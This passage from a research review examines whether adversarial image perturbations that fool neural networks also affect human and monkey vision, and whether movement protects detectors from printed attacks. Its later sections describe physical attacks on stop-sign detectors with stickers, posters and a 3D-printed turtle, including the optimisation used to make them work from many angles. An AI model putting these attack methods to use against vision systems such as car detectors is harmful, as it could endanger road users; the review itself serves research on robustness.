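If people were going by loose resemblances such as colour, they should choose the machine's label less often when the other labels share the resemblance. Dujmović and colleagues tested this with ten of the abstract patterns and four labels for each. A network classified one pattern, which contains a bright orange curve, as a volcano with more than 99% confidence. Half of the 200 participants chose between "volcano" and three random labels, and the other half between "volcano", "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp", all of which can contain a similar curve. Across the ten patterns, participants chose the network's label 49.8%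 of the time when the alternatives were random and 28.5% when they shared the resemblance. Guessing would give 25%.

Firestone objected that Dujmović and colleagues had picked, by eye, labels that would attract other people, so a drop in agreement was to be expected. The team acknowledged this risk and agreed that the result does not prove that agreement would be near chance with all 1,000 ImageNet labels. But the network chose "volcano" with near certainty from those 1,000 labels, which included the look-alikes. People could tell that the picture looked more like a volcano than like a random object, but they could not pick "volcano" out from the look-alikes.

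People's agreement with the network also depended on which image represented a label. The team asked 100 people to pick the most and least convincing of five patterns that a network gave the same label. New participants then saw either the convincing patterns or the unconvincing ones, and chose between the network's label and random labels. Agreement was well above chance for the convincing patterns and below chance for the unconvincing ones, although the network was equally confident about both. For "tile roof", changing the picture reduced agreement from 75% in the earlier experiment to about 17%.

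Agreement also depended on the method of attack. For patterns that fooled a network trained on handwritten digits, it was 13.5% with one method and 10.4% with another, where chance was 10%. The team also made its own images resembling television static by starting from random pixels and following a network's gradient. People asked to pick which of three images matched a label performed at chance overall, and they did not do significantly better than chance on any single image.

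Zhou and Firestone suggested that people would do better with images that fool many networks. They conjectured that if an attack is visible, works across systems and fools a machine that recognises objects as well as people do, its images will tend to look to people like the target. Dujmović and colleagues chose 20 patterns to which at least nine of ten networks gave the same label. Any two networks agreed more than 90% of the time. People again agreed with the networks more often than chance when the alternatives were random, but less often than chance when they were look-alikes. The results therefore fit the conjecture if "look like the target" means looking more like the target than like a random object, but not if it means that people would choose the target over look-alike alternatives.

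### Limits of the eye and the screen

Zhou and Firestone expected people to miss some perturbations for reasons unrelated to how they recognise objects. The panda perturbation is the extreme case, because a screen cannot display it. Others can be displayed but may still be too faint for the eye, given its limited sharpness and sensitivity to contrast.

Dujmović and colleagues doubt that this is the main explanation. The same procedure produced some patterns that people could match to the label and others that they could not, and there is no reason to think that only the ones people could not match relied on invisible detail. Attackers can also fool networks with changes anyone can see, such as recolouring an object or turning it to an odd angle. Firestone accepts this argument for the abstract patterns but not for television static. His distinction is reasonable, because people can see that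 a picture is full of static and still miss the slight structure in it that changes a network's answer.

Zhou and Firestone also doubted that anyone could see a gibbon in a panda picture altered by tiny changes to every pixel, even in a forced choice. They could not test this with their own images, because their attacks had left visible marks.

### Pairs of almost identical pictures

Veerabadran and colleagues tested much fainter perturbations. Their paper opens with the 2018 brief-viewing experiment, so those 38 observers are not additional evidence. The new results come from online participants who viewed two versions of the same photograph side by side, for as long as they liked, and chose the one that looked more like a named target. The perturbations were generated using six ordinary ImageNet networks and changed pixel values by at most 2, 4, 8 or 16 out of 255.

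Because both versions show the same object, recognising it does not help anyone choose. If people were insensitive to the perturbations, they would pick each version half the time.

| People | The two versions | Extra choices for the version the networks favoured |
|---|---|---|
| 389 | A cat perturbed to be more cat-like, and the same cat perturbed to be less cat-like | 3 to 5 points above 50% |
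| 396 | Another object perturbed towards "cat", and the same object with that perturbation mirrored left to right | 5 to 7 points |
| 389 | Another object perturbed towards "cat", and the same object perturbed towards "truck" | 5 to 7 points |

The ranges are 95% confidence intervals for the average over all four budgets. Cats and trucks are examples of the several categories used. Each person made 96 real choices, so each experiment collected more than 37,000 choices, enough to distinguish a small preference from chance.

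The experiments have different weaknesses. A perturbation that makes a cat more cat-like may just sharpen the picture, and the opposite perturbation may blur it. Mirroring the perturbation rules that out, as turning it upside down did in the 2018 experiment, but the mirrored version may be more or less noticeable than the original. The researchers found that images perturbed towards the target looked more distorted than the mirrored ones, but a further control indicated that people were not choosing on that basis.

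The comparison between "cat" and "truck" is the most convincing because people judged the same pair of pictures under both questions, "Which is more cat-like?" and "Which is more truck-like?" Someone who always chose the sharper or less distorted picture would agree with the networks on one question and disagree on the other, so that habit could not produce an overall lean towards the networks' answers. People's choices instead changed with the question. However, the question is strange when both pictures show an omelette, and participants may have interpreted it in different ways.

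People's preference grew with the budget but was already detectable at two steps, slightly below the 1% limit in the crocodile conjecture. In the cat-or-truck experiment, people chose the version the networks favoured 52% of the time at that budget, while a network that the attackers had not used chose it 85.3% of the time. If every choice made without detecting the signal is a guess, people detected it on about 4% of trials and the network on about 71%. Inattention cannot account for this difference. People would have had to ignore the pictures on 94% of trials to bring a preference of 85.3% down to 52%, and the researchers removed people who failed easy check questions.

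These results show that faint perturbations generated from machine vision models can influence people, even without a short exposure. The model of the retina wasn't essential either, since adding it made no clear difference to people's choices.

### Edges and shape

To find out what people were responding to, Veerabadran and colleagues compared perturbations from convolutional networks with perturbations from self-attention networks, which can relate distant parts of a picture directly. Another 396 people saw two versions of the same photograph, one from each kind of network, both perturbed towards the same wrong label with a budget of 16. Asked which looked more like the target, they chose the self-attention version 10 to 13 percentage points more often than chance.

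The self-attention perturbations contained more edges, and these often followed outlines in the photograph. The self-attention network also relied somewhat more on shape, classifying objects by shape rather than surface 46.9% of the time, compared with 41.7% for the convolutional network. People tended to have a stronger preference within a pair when the difference in edges was larger.

But that correlation was only 0.16, so edges leave most of the variation in people's choices unexplained. The two kinds of network also differ in other ways. When the researchers tested each kind separately, people chose the target 52.5% of the time for self-attention and 51.5% for convolution, a gap too small to show a reliable difference. Shape cues probably make a perturbation more effective on people, but the experiment does not show that people respond only to those cues.

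Both kinds of network predicted people's choices to some extent, even though self-attention networks are not wired like the brain. The researchers therefore suggest that the overlap comes from the photographs. People and networks may both have picked up subtle regularities in the structure of natural images, although networks give those regularities far more weight.

### A 55% preference between two cats

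Suppose 100 people see two copies of a cat photograph, one perturbed towards "truck" and the other towards "chair". When asked which looks more like a truck, 55 choose the truck version and 45 choose the chair version. When asked what each picture shows, all 100 answer "cat" both times. Both results can hold because people answering the first question compare two faint traces of a truck, while people naming a picture weigh one such trace against an obvious cat.

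A standard model of perception shows how large the difference can be. It treats each impression as a true strength plus random noise, with strength measured in standard deviations of the noise. If the trace of a truck is stronger in one picture by d, the chance of choosing that picture is

P = Φ(d/√2),

where Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below z. A preference of 55% requires a d of only about 0.18.

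Suppose the impression of a cat is 5 units stronger than the impression of a truck in the chair version. Noise would then make someone call the picture a truck about once in 5,000 looks. In the truck version the gap is 4.82 units, and the mistake would happen about once in 3,000 looks. So the same perturbation changes five answers in a hundred when people choose between the two pictures, but only about one answer in 8,000 when they name what they see. The 5 units are an assumption, but any large gap gives a similar result.

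The example separates three claims that people often run together:

- People can predict the machine if they can work out that it answered "truck".
- People are sensitive to the signal if the perturbation moves their choices towards "truck", whether or not they notice it.
- People are fooled if they take the cat for a truck.

Zhou and Firestone's experiments mainly support the claim about prediction, within the limits that Dujmović and colleagues found. The experiments with paired pictures support the claim about sensitivity. Elsayed and Mozer (2024) report in *Images altered to trick machine vision can influence humans too* that participants in the paired-picture experiments typically felt their choices were arbitrary, so they were unlikely to be working out what a machine would answer.

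Forced-choice tests are good at revealing this kind of sensitivity. In *Can you hear me now?*, Lepori and Firestone (2020) showed this with recordings that attackers had distorted so that a speech-recognition program could still follow them but no listener could write them down. Listeners could nevertheless distinguish the recordings from the same clips played backwards, supply the last word of familiar phrases and solve simple sums. But the recordings began as real sentences, so listeners were recovering speech that was there, whereas a photograph of a cat altered to make a machine see a truck never contained a truck.

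Forced choice is a poorer test of whether people are fooled, because some answers are guesses. Borji added a "Cannot tell" button to his test to separate lucky guesses from recognition.

In *Adversarial Examples Transfer from Machines to Humans*, Sohl-Dickstein (2023) takes the lean of 2 to 3 points at the smallest budget as a warning that AI could manipulate people with targeted images. A lean that small could matter across a very large audience. But participants had no other reason to prefer either picture, whereas voters and shoppers usually have other reasons for their choices. Veerabadran and colleagues also leave open whether an attack could change anything beyond physical resemblance, such as how trustworthy a politician looks.

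### Naming a single picture

Veerabadran and colleagues also tested directly whether people are fooled, by showing them one altered picture at a time and asking what it was. People made relatively few errors even with a perturbation budget of 16, about six times the limit in the crocodile conjecture. This result fits the conjecture, although these perturbations too came from attacks on networks.

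Bartoldson and colleagues claim that common attacks fool people, because people misclassify roughly one in ten attacked CIFAR-10 images. These images are so small that they contain little more detail than a person needs to recognize them, and the researchers suggest that the perturbations may disturb the same scales of detail that people rely on. Such damage could stop someone from recognizing a cat without making them see the truck that the network reports. The person would have made an error, but the attack transfers in the full sense only if they see a truck too.

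## Whether a small change to an image can change what people report

The perturbations in the paired-picture experiments came from ordinary networks and shifted people's choices by only a few percentage points. Perturbations computed from robust networks affect people far more, probably because adversarial training removes the networks' sensitivity to faint patterns spread across the picture. An attacker who follows an ordinary network's gradient adds more of these patterns, and people barely respond to them. To change a robust network's answer, an attacker has to alter something the network still uses, such as an outline or an eye, and people use many of the same features.

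### Nine animals and a budget of 30

Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, measured how large the effect is. They later published the work as *Strong and Precise Modulation of Human Percepts via Robustified ANNs*. Instead of capping the change to each colour value, they capped the total length of the perturbation,

‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + δ₂² + δ₃² + …),

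with colour values running from 0 to 1. No two pictures of 224 by 224 pixels can be further apart than √150,528, or about 388. Two photographs from the collection they used are typically about 130 apart.

The main experiments limited each change to a Euclidean length of 30, with colour values scaled from 0 to 1. This is enough to shift every value by 7.7% of its range, or about 20 steps out of 255, or to turn 300 pixels from black to white and leave the other 49,876 alone. Random changes of this length barely affected people, who made errors on 13.4% of the changed pictures and 11.6% of clean ones.

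The 119 participants, recruited online, saw each picture for 200 milliseconds with no mask. They then chose from nine options (dog, cat, frog, turtle, bird, primate, fish, crab and insect), so guessing would be right 11% of the time. When the attacker aimed for any wrong answer, about 90% of answers did not name the original animal. When the attacker picked a target animal in advance, people chose it about 60% of the time.

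Perturbations of the same length from an ordinary version of the network had almost no effect on people. Blending in a little of a real photograph of the target animal also had almost no effect. The size of the perturbation alone therefore cannot explain the result, and the choice of guiding network mattered a great deal. Perturbations affected people most when the guiding network had been adversarially trained with a perturbation budget of 3, and less when that budget was 1 or 10.

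Looking longer did not help people much. Gaziv and colleagues repeated part of the experiment with a budget of 20 and found similar effects at viewing times from 100 milliseconds to 800, which is enough for about three fixations. In the experiment on unusual poses, extra time had corrected nearly all of people's mistakes. This contrast suggests that the effect of these perturbations does not depend on hurried processing. The perturbations add evidence for another animal to the picture, and people can see that evidence better when they look longer.

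For a fairer comparison with people, Gaziv and colleagues also tested the perturbations on a second robust network of the same design, trained separately and not attacked directly. People needed about twice as much perturbation as this network to make the same share of errors, a much smaller gap than when the perturbations are generated using an ordinary network.

### Distance from the crocodile conjecture

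This experiment comes much closer to what Wichmann and Geirhos asked for than the 2018 experiment with cats and dogs. The 200-millisecond exposure meets their condition, and people recognised the clean pictures well. The attack also worked on arbitrary photographs from phones and the web, where people chose the target 55% of the time. The pictures were six degrees across, which is smaller than in 2018 but still wider than the central part of the fovea.

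The budget of 30 is nearly eight times what Wichmann and Geirhos allow. They let each value change by at most 0.01, which limits the length of the whole perturbation to 0.01 × 388, or about 3.9.

| Change to a 224 by 224 picture | Length |
|---|---|
| One pixel turned from black to white | 1.7 |
| Longest change the crocodile conjecture allows | 3.9 |
| Longest change under the usual ImageNet budget of 4/255 | 6.1 |
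| Change at which people first chose the target more than 10% of the time | about 9 |
| Main budget of Gaziv and colleagues | 30 |
| Typical distance between two photographs | about 130 |

The estimate of 9 is for the most effective network, and it is still more than twice the limit of 3.9, for a far weaker effect than the conjecture concerns. Even a success at 3.9 might not count, because a perturbation of that length can break the 1% rule by changing a few pixels a lot. These results therefore don't refute the conjecture. But they show only the smallest changes that could be found using one imperfect model of human vision. Gaziv and colleagues expect that better models exist, and using them might reveal shorter perturbations.

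The participants made mistakes if the correct answer is the animal photographed, but not if it is what the picture now shows. In the second case, the experiment shows only how small a change can turn one kind of picture into another, not a fault in human vision. The word "wormholes" in the original title refers to these short paths between kinds of picture.

### Attacks on neurons in a monkey's visual cortex

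Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations*, attacked the brain more directly. They recorded from 21 sites in a monkey's inferior temporal cortex (IT), the late visual area where cells respond to objects. An electrode at each site picks up a small group of neurons. If r(x) is the site's firing rate for picture x, its sensitivity is

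s(ε) = average over pictures of [max over ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε of |r(x) − r(x + δ)|] / σ,

where σ is the usual variation in its rate from one clean picture to another. Dividing by σ allows a comparison with units in a network, whose outputs are not in spikes per second.

Since nobody can compute a neuron's gradient, the team attacked a stand-in, a robust network with an extra layer fitted to the 21 sites. They showed the monkey the clean and attacked pictures for 100 milliseconds each, used the recordings to improve the stand-in, and attacked it again the next day. The attacks became much stronger over six days, and for perturbations of length 1, the effect on the neurons grew by a factor of 2.7 between the second day and the last.

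Units in an ordinary network were about ten times as sensitive as the monkey's neurons. Units in two robust networks were slightly less sensitive than the neurons, so brain cells are not unusually stable compared with robust networks. Better attacks could only widen the gap between the neurons and the robust networks, because the attacks relied on an imperfect stand-in for the neurons and could only underestimate their sensitivity.

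A site's preference for certain objects was also easy to override. The team took pictures from the category that a site responded to least and perturbed them until the site fired as strongly as it did for its preferred category. On average, this took a perturbation of length 4.0. At length 10, the sites fired at about 310 spikes a second, compared with 216 for their preferred categories.

A length of 4.0 is almost the limit in the crocodile conjecture, and there is no sign that people relabel pictures after changes that small. This is compatible with Guo and colleagues' result because each of their attacks targeted a single site, whereas recognition draws on many neurons. A large change in one neuron's firing may leave the overall pattern nearly the same. They measured firing rates and did not ask the monkey to identify anything, so their result cannot establish how easily its perception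 would change.

### Predicting neurons and controlling them

In a follow-up, *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025) tried to control several neural sites at once. They recorded from about ten sites at a time in three monkeys, fitted a robust network to the recordings overnight, and tested new image perturbations the next day. One aim was to excite a chosen site without affecting its neighbours. In the best example, the chosen site fired at 54 to 294 spikes a second for clean photographs and averaged 514 for the perturbed versions, which hardly affected the other sites.

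When the target was a combination of sites, the intended change was about 2.6 times as large as the side effects. The network had predicted a stronger and cleaner result. It had also predicted that no single perturbation would work on every picture, so the team computed a new one for each.

They then imitated eye movements by showing eight parts of a larger scene one after another, for about 180 milliseconds each. Control remained almost as strong as with unrelated pictures. But the monkeys kept their gaze still, and the experimenters knew in advance which part would appear next. An attacker facing a person who looks around freely would have to compute each perturbation as the gaze moved.

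The perturbed pictures looked nearly unchanged to the researchers, who did not test what monkeys or people saw in them. Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues suggest that many different states of IT may correspond to the same perception. If so, control over neurons is weaker evidence than it seems that an attack can change what someone reports.

Using images to control neurons reveals differences between networks that ordinary tests miss. Prince, Lo and colleagues (2025) proposed judging networks by how precisely images made with them can raise or lower a neuron's firing. *Feature accentuation along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences in model-brain alignment* made one such comparison between an ordinary network and a robust one. The two predicted IT responses to natural photographs almost equally well, but the robust network's images controlled the neurons far more precisely.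 Prince and colleagues again found stronger control with robust networks in 2026, according to Reznik and colleagues.

Two models can predict a neuron's responses about equally well but differ in how effectively they can be used to change those responses. Suppose a neuron responds only to a feature a, which varies across photographs with a standard deviation of 10. A model predicts a + 5b, where b is an unrelated fine pattern with a standard deviation of only 0.1. The model still accounts for more than 99% of the variation in the neuron's response to ordinary photographs, because b varies so little. But an attacker who follows the model's gradient changes b by five units for every unit of a. A perturbation of length 1 then changes a, and so the neuron's response, by only 1/√26, or about 0.2, when changing a alone would have changed it by 1.

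*A Regression Theory of Dissociation between Brain Prediction and Control* uses a simplified linear model to explain the same kind of gap. It reports that networks that fail at control tend to produce fine-grained image changes, which have less effect on neurons. This also fits the results on people. An ordinary network may agree with people about nearly every normal photograph and still be a poor guide to which image changes would affect people.

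### Attacked pictures that no longer fit their labels

If attacks on robust networks can change what people see, they may make those networks' test scores unreliable. Bartoldson and colleagues investigated this with their own CIFAR-10 network, whose robust accuracy is 73.71%. AutoAttack had successfully perturbed 2,629 of the 10,000 test pictures, and three people and the AI model GPT-4 labelled all 2,629.

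The well-known estimate of 90.46% for human accuracy rests on an assumption that people would label the other 7,371 attacked pictures correctly. If a is people's accuracy on the difficult pictures, then

7,371 + 2,629a = 9,046, which gives a ≈ 0.64.

People therefore got about 64% of the difficult pictures right. If they had got 2% of the others wrong, the overall figure would fall to 89%.

People would have made some of the remaining errors without the attack. Bartoldson and colleagues report that people's accuracy was 25% lower on the attacked pictures than on the clean originals. Accuracy on the originals was therefore roughly 85 to 89%, depending on whether the 25% is a proportion or a difference in percentage points. This means more than a tenth of these pictures were hard to recognise before anyone altered them. The perturbations lowered accuracy by 21 to 25 percentage points, equivalent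 to about 6% of the whole test set.

The team called 727 of the pictures invalid, meaning that the original label no longer fitted. A picture counted as valid if at least two of the four raters got it right, or if one did with high confidence. In 39% of the invalid pictures (roughly 280), most people gave the same wrong answer as the network. These are the clearest cases of transfer, because the perturbation changed what people saw to match the network's output. In the example that opens the team's online *Human Perception Robustness Quiz*, a horse becomes a dog. The other invalid pictures didn't clearly show anything.

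Three features of the study limit what it can show about people. All three participants belonged to the research team and knew the ten categories well. CIFAR-10 pictures are only 32 pixels wide, so a horse's muzzle may cover just a few pixels, and changing each pixel's value by 3% of the range can alter the muzzle's shape more than the same change would in a large photograph. Finally, the attack was aimed at the network, and the team warns that its figures do not represent how people would perform if they were attacked directly.

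Even so, the invalid pictures change how to read the benchmark. If a human-like observer could score at most 90.46%, the network has covered 81% of the distance to the maximum, not 74%. To score 99%, a network would have to keep answering "horse" for pictures that people call dogs, so beyond a certain point a higher score would mean less human-like vision.

Removing the invalid pictures raises the network's score to 79.49% and the human estimate to 96.46%. Part of the rise in the human figure follows from the method, because pictures were removed based on the raters' own errors. The list of invalid pictures also applies only to this network, since an attack on another network would alter the pictures differently. An attack on an ordinary network would probably make far fewer of them invalid, so there is no single maximum for human accuracy on CIFAR-10.

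Bartoldson and colleagues also trained networks of many sizes and, from the trend, predict that robust accuracy will level off near 90% however much computing power and training data a developer uses. Reaching even the human estimate with 2024 methods would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of that year's best chips. The predicted limit and the human estimate, both about 90%, may agree partly by chance, but spoiled labels could plausibly explain both. The attacks used in training can also spoil labels. One attack made a horse look partly like a dog, and adversarial training would then have taught the network to call the altered image a horse.

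### Pictures that divide robust networks

A robust network's weak points overlap with people's, but that leaves open whether the two sort pictures in the same way. The 1,008 pictures that Reznik and colleagues made to set four robust networks at odds test this. For each one, the team took two of the networks and two labels, such as "lion" and "race car", and searched for a picture x that minimised

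−log p₁(A | x) − log p₂(B | x).

Here p₁(A | x) is the probability the first network gives label A, and p₂(B | x) is the probability the second gives label B. The sum is smallest when each network assigns a high probability to a different label. The search adjusted the inputs of an image generator instead of individual pixels, so the results contained object-like forms and not just noise.

The four networks matched people's choices only 48.6 to 51.3% of the time, but their average was bound to be 50% whatever people chose.

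Reznik and colleagues reply that this does not force each network to score 50%. When they simulated people who chose the way one of the networks did, that network scored 85 to 88%. Their experiment therefore rules out that one of the four had captured human categories and the others had not, but it cannot measure how human-like the four are as a group. Two networks that each matched people on 99% of ordinary pictures could still each score 50% on the pictures they disagreed with each other about.

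The 17 further robust networks provide stronger evidence, because their average agreement with people, 67.3%, was not fixed in advance. The best of them reached 73.2%, while participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Networks with higher robust accuracy did not agree with people noticeably more often, though a moderate trend could easily go undetected in a sample of 17.

This comparison still favours people somewhat. Robust networks had disagreed about these pictures, and the 17 networks had been trained in similar ways, so such networks probably agree with people on ordinary photographs more than 67.3% of the time. Nobody searched for pictures on which two people would disagree. Reznik and colleagues acknowledge that individual observers may have their own weak points, which experimenters cannot yet target.

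### Decision signals in monkeys and networks

A test using pictures that were not designed to make networks disagree supports the same conclusion. Qian, Geisler and Wei (2025), in *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation*, used existing recordings from two monkeys that had viewed 3,200 pictures of objects in eight categories. For each pair of categories, such as cars and boats, they found the combination of neurons that best separated the two. They then scored each picture by how strongly the neurons' activity indicated "car" rather than "boat". They computed the same scores from the units of networks and correlated the two sets of scores across pictures, correcting for noise.

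| Comparison | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| One monkey with the other | 0.57 |
| 43 ordinary networks with the monkeys | 0.29 |
| 9 robust networks with the monkeys | 0.27 |
| Robust networks with one another | 0.69 |

Adversarial training made the networks more like each other but no more like the monkeys. Among the ordinary networks, those with higher accuracy on ImageNet matched the monkeys less well (correlation −0.70). The evidence comes from only two monkeys, which just watched the pictures, so the researchers inferred their "decisions" from neural activity. Objects such as cars and tables may also matter less to monkeys than to people.

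Qian and colleagues developed this measure partly because of a weakness in error consistency, the κ used in many comparisons between people and networks. When two observers differ in accuracy by d, κ can be no higher than

(1 − d)² / (1 + d²).

If the two differ in accuracy by 30 percentage points, the limit is 0.45, even if they find exactly the same pictures difficult. Some of the low values between people and networks may therefore reflect unequal accuracy more than different ways of seeing. The new measure avoids this problem and still shows a difference between people and networks.

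### Shared weak points and different boundaries

These results are easier to reconcile if one pictures the direction of an attack. Let g be the direction that changes a network's answer fastest and h the direction that would change a person's answer fastest. For a small perturbation of length ε along g, the effect on the person is roughly

ε × (the person's sensitivity) × cos θ,

where θ is the angle between g and h. If a person and a network were equally sensitive, and the perturbation had to be twice as long to have the same effect on the person, then cos θ would be 0.5 and the angle 60 degrees. In a space of 150,528 dimensions, two directions picked at random typically have a cosine of about 1/388. A cosine of 0.5 is an enormous overlap by comparison, quite enough for a strong attack, yet the two directions are still far from identical.

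Adversarial training removes little of the remaining difference. With the usual ImageNet perturbation budget, it trains the network to keep the same answer within a distance of about 6 from each training photograph, but photographs typically lie about 130 apart. In the spaces between, the training does not force the network's boundaries to fall where people would put them. Reznik and colleagues searched those spaces and found disagreements for every pair of networks and labels they tried.

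As an attacker gradually sharpens a dog's ears and shortens its muzzle in an image, a person and a robust network may both change their label from "dog" to "cat", but at different points. They may also give different labels to an unfamiliar animal that resembles both a dog and a cat. A robust network is therefore a good tool for finding changes that affect people, but high robust accuracy is weak evidence that the network classifies images as people do.

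## Whether movement protects a viewer from adversarial images and objects

In most of the experiments so far, the attacker changed the pixels of one picture, and the network or the person received exactly that picture. An attacker who prints a perturbation and sticks it on a road sign has less control. A passing camera photographs the sign from many distances and angles, which stretches, shrinks or blurs the pattern in the image. If the pattern misleads a network from only a few positions, movement should protect machines too, and tests on single frames exaggerate the danger.

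### Printed stop signs seen from a car

Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) made this case for self-driving cars in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*. They photographed stop signs from a car and made adversarial versions of the images to attack YOLO, a program that finds and labels objects in a scene. They then printed 100 signs and their altered versions on A4 paper and photographed the prints from two distances.

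| Print | YOLO found the sign at 0.5 m | YOLO found the sign at 1.5 m |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 65% | 28% |
| One-step attack | 57% | 29% |
| Attack in many small steps | 29% | 27% |
| Search for a small sufficient change | 34% | 33% |

The attack computed in many small steps more than halved the detection rate at half a metre but had almost no effect at a metre and a half. Lu and colleagues concluded that distance destroys the fine detail that such perturbations depend on. But YOLO also missed 72% of the unaltered signs at the longer distance, so the attacks had few correct detections to prevent.

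Distance can also help the attacker. The team's attacks on a separate traffic-sign classifier produced coarser perturbations. The one-step attack lowered the detection rate from 67% to 47% at half a metre, and from 30% to 7% at a metre and a half. A coarse pattern probably survives at distances where a fine one blurs away, so each perturbation works best at its own range of distances.

For a more realistic test, the researchers attached larger prints, still smaller than an actual sign, to a real stop sign and drove towards it several times, recording two frames a second. YOLO rarely mislabelled the altered signs. It labelled one as a sports ball in two frames and correctly in the rest. In the laboratory, it labelled a print about 20 cm from the camera as a toilet, but only from one angle. Lu and colleagues argued that a car could ignore such brief mistakes by taking a majority vote over recent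 frames.

They acknowledged that their attack on YOLO was not ideal, because much of it targeted parts of the program's output unrelated to stop signs. They also left open whether someone could make a perturbation that works from most positions.

### A turtle that looks like a rifle from most sides

Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, answered that question in the same month. They agreed that ordinary attacks are fragile. The team's web page, labsix's *physical objects that fool neural nets*, has an adversarial photograph of a cat that the network recognises as a tabby again after a slight rotation. Their solution was to include the changes of view in the attacker's search:

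max over x′ of [ average over views v of log p(t | v(x′)) ].

Here x′ is the altered picture or the altered surface of an object, v(x′) is what the camera records from one position in one kind of light, and p(t | v(x′)) is the probability the network gives to the attacker's target label t. A pattern that works from only one angle scores badly when averaged over many views, so the search favours patterns that work from many angles. A second term in the search keeps the visible change small, averaged over the same views.

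The researchers first tested flat pictures. They altered 1,000 ImageNet photographs and put each through 1,000 random combinations of rotation, resizing, shifting, brightness and noise. The network gave the target label 96.4% of the time and the correct label 0.9% of the time. It labelled the unaltered photographs correctly in 70.0% of the same kind of tests.

They then printed two solid objects in colour and photographed each of them 100 times from different viewpoints. The network labelled the turtle "rifle", the target label, in 82 photographs, gave another wrong label in 16, and recognised a turtle in only two. It labelled a baseball designed to be labelled "espresso" as the target in 59 photographs, gave another wrong label in 31, and was correct in ten. The network had recognised the unaltered versions of both objects every time.

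The attackers had full access to this network, so the experiment is a severe test of the machine. Athalye and colleagues measured only the network's answers, so it does not compare the machine with people. But it does show that seeing an object from many sides is not enough to protect a camera from adversarial objects.

Movement still makes the attacker's task harder. Athalye and colleagues found that a wider range of views generally required a larger perturbation, and that solid objects generally required a larger one than flat pictures. A simple model shows why, and also why the extra cost may be limited. Suppose that in each of n views there is one direction of change that misleads the network fastest, and that the cosine of the angle between any two of these directions is ρ. A perturbation that serves all the views equally has, in each view, only a fraction of the effect it would have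 if the attacker had aimed at that view alone. The fraction is

√(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n).

If the directions are unrelated, ρ is zero. With 100 views the fraction is a tenth, so the attacker needs a perturbation ten times as long. If ρ is 0.25, the fraction never falls below a half, so doubling the length is enough however many views the camera collects. Extra views therefore protect a network best when its weak points differ from view to view, and much less when the same surface pattern can mislead it from every side.

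### Voting over video frames

A year after the stop-sign experiment by Lu and colleagues, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues attacked a newer version of YOLO with patterns meant to keep it from detecting a stop sign (*Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*, 2018). One pattern was a poster that covered the whole sign, and the other was a pair of stickers. People could see both, but the researchers tried to make them look like graffiti or tricks of the light. Their early patterns had failed when the sign appeared in a different part of the picture, so they varied the sign's position and rotation while searching for patterns that worked.

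They started filming each sign from about nine metres away and stopped when it left the picture. They also ran the videos through a second detector, Faster R-CNN, which they had not used to design the patterns. The table gives the share of frames in which each detector missed the sign. The last column gives the calculated rate at which a majority vote over five outdoor frames would miss the sign if errors in different frames were independent.

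| Detector and pattern | Indoors | Outdoors | Outdoors, vote of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO v2, poster | 85.6% | 72.5% | 87% |
| YOLO v2, stickers | 85.0% | 63.5% | 74% |
| Faster R-CNN, poster | 85.9% | 40.2% | 32% |
| Faster R-CNN, stickers | 58.9% | 18.9% | 5% |

The majority vote that Lu and colleagues recommended strengthens whichever answer is more common, so it helps against attacks that succeed in a minority of frames but does harm when they succeed in most. It would have helped Faster R-CNN outdoors, where the detector usually found the sign, but it would have made YOLO miss the sign more often. For the printed turtle, five independent votes would raise the chance of the answer "rifle" from 82% to 96%.

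A car could follow a more cautious rule and stop whenever it detects a stop sign in a few frames. YOLO still detected the sign in 59 of the 215 outdoor frames with the poster and 84 of the 230 with the stickers, so such a car might well have stopped. But this rule would also let an attacker make the car brake where there is no sign. In a preliminary test, Eykholt and colleagues put different stickers on a cupboard and an office wall, and YOLO reported nonexistent stop signs in 25 to 79% of frames.

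The patterns were weakest when the camera could make out only the sign's shape, general colour and lettering, as in poor light, from far away or at a sharp angle. Eykholt and colleagues suggest that an attacker would then have to change the sign's apparent outline. People also use the outline to recognise signs, so drivers might notice such a change more easily than a few stickers.

The experiment tested detectors on their own. Eykholt and colleagues left open whether the attack would fool a car's complete control system, which they expected to act on a majority of predictions. Both detectors are several generations old, so the percentages do not show how often a car on the road in 2026 would miss such a sign.

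### Flicker in ordinary video

Movement can also cause mistakes when there is no attacker. In *Do Image Classifiers Generalize Across Time?*, Shankar, Ramanan and colleagues studied networks that recognise an object in one frame of a video and mislabel it in the next. They chose one frame from each of 3,139 videos and took up to ten frames (about a third of a second) on either side. Four reviewers removed any frame that looked noticeably different from the chosen frame, for example because the object had moved a long way or the picture had blurred.

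Each network received two scores. The ordinary score counted only the first frame. The strict score counted a whole set of similar frames as wrong if the network made a mistake on any of them. The strict score resembles robust accuracy, except that the changes come from the video instead of an attacker. Across the networks tested, the strict score was lower by a median of 16 percentage points on one collection of videos and 10 points on the other.

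CLIP, a model trained on more than 400 million images from the web, did much better, but its accuracy still fell from 95.3% to 89.2% on the first collection and from 95.2% to 88.5% on the second. Resistance to attacks gave little extra stability. On the second collection, an ordinary ImageNet network's accuracy fell from 57.0% to 43.8%, while a robust network's fell from 53.6% to 43.2%.

The strict score also roughly indicates how much a vote over neighbouring frames could help. If CLIP's errors had been independent, it would have labelled all of about 20 similar frames correctly less than 40% of the time. It did so 89.2% of the time, so its errors must cluster heavily. When it mislabels an object in one frame, it often mislabels the same object in the next. A vote over five neighbouring frames would therefore help much less than a vote over five independent ones.

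Frames further apart in time are likely to differ more, but waiting for them delays the answer, and a car travelling at 50 km/h covers almost 14 metres in a second. Shankar and colleagues note that smoothing a network's answers over time works fairly well on recorded video, but is less effective on live video and also adds a delay.

These results show that a moving camera brings both extra evidence and extra chances to fail. The evidence helps only a machine that can combine the frames, and the networks in this test labelled each frame separately. The results don't show whether people also give different labels to similar frames, because the reviewers only judged whether the frames looked alike and whether the labels were right.

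### Machines that imitate eye movements

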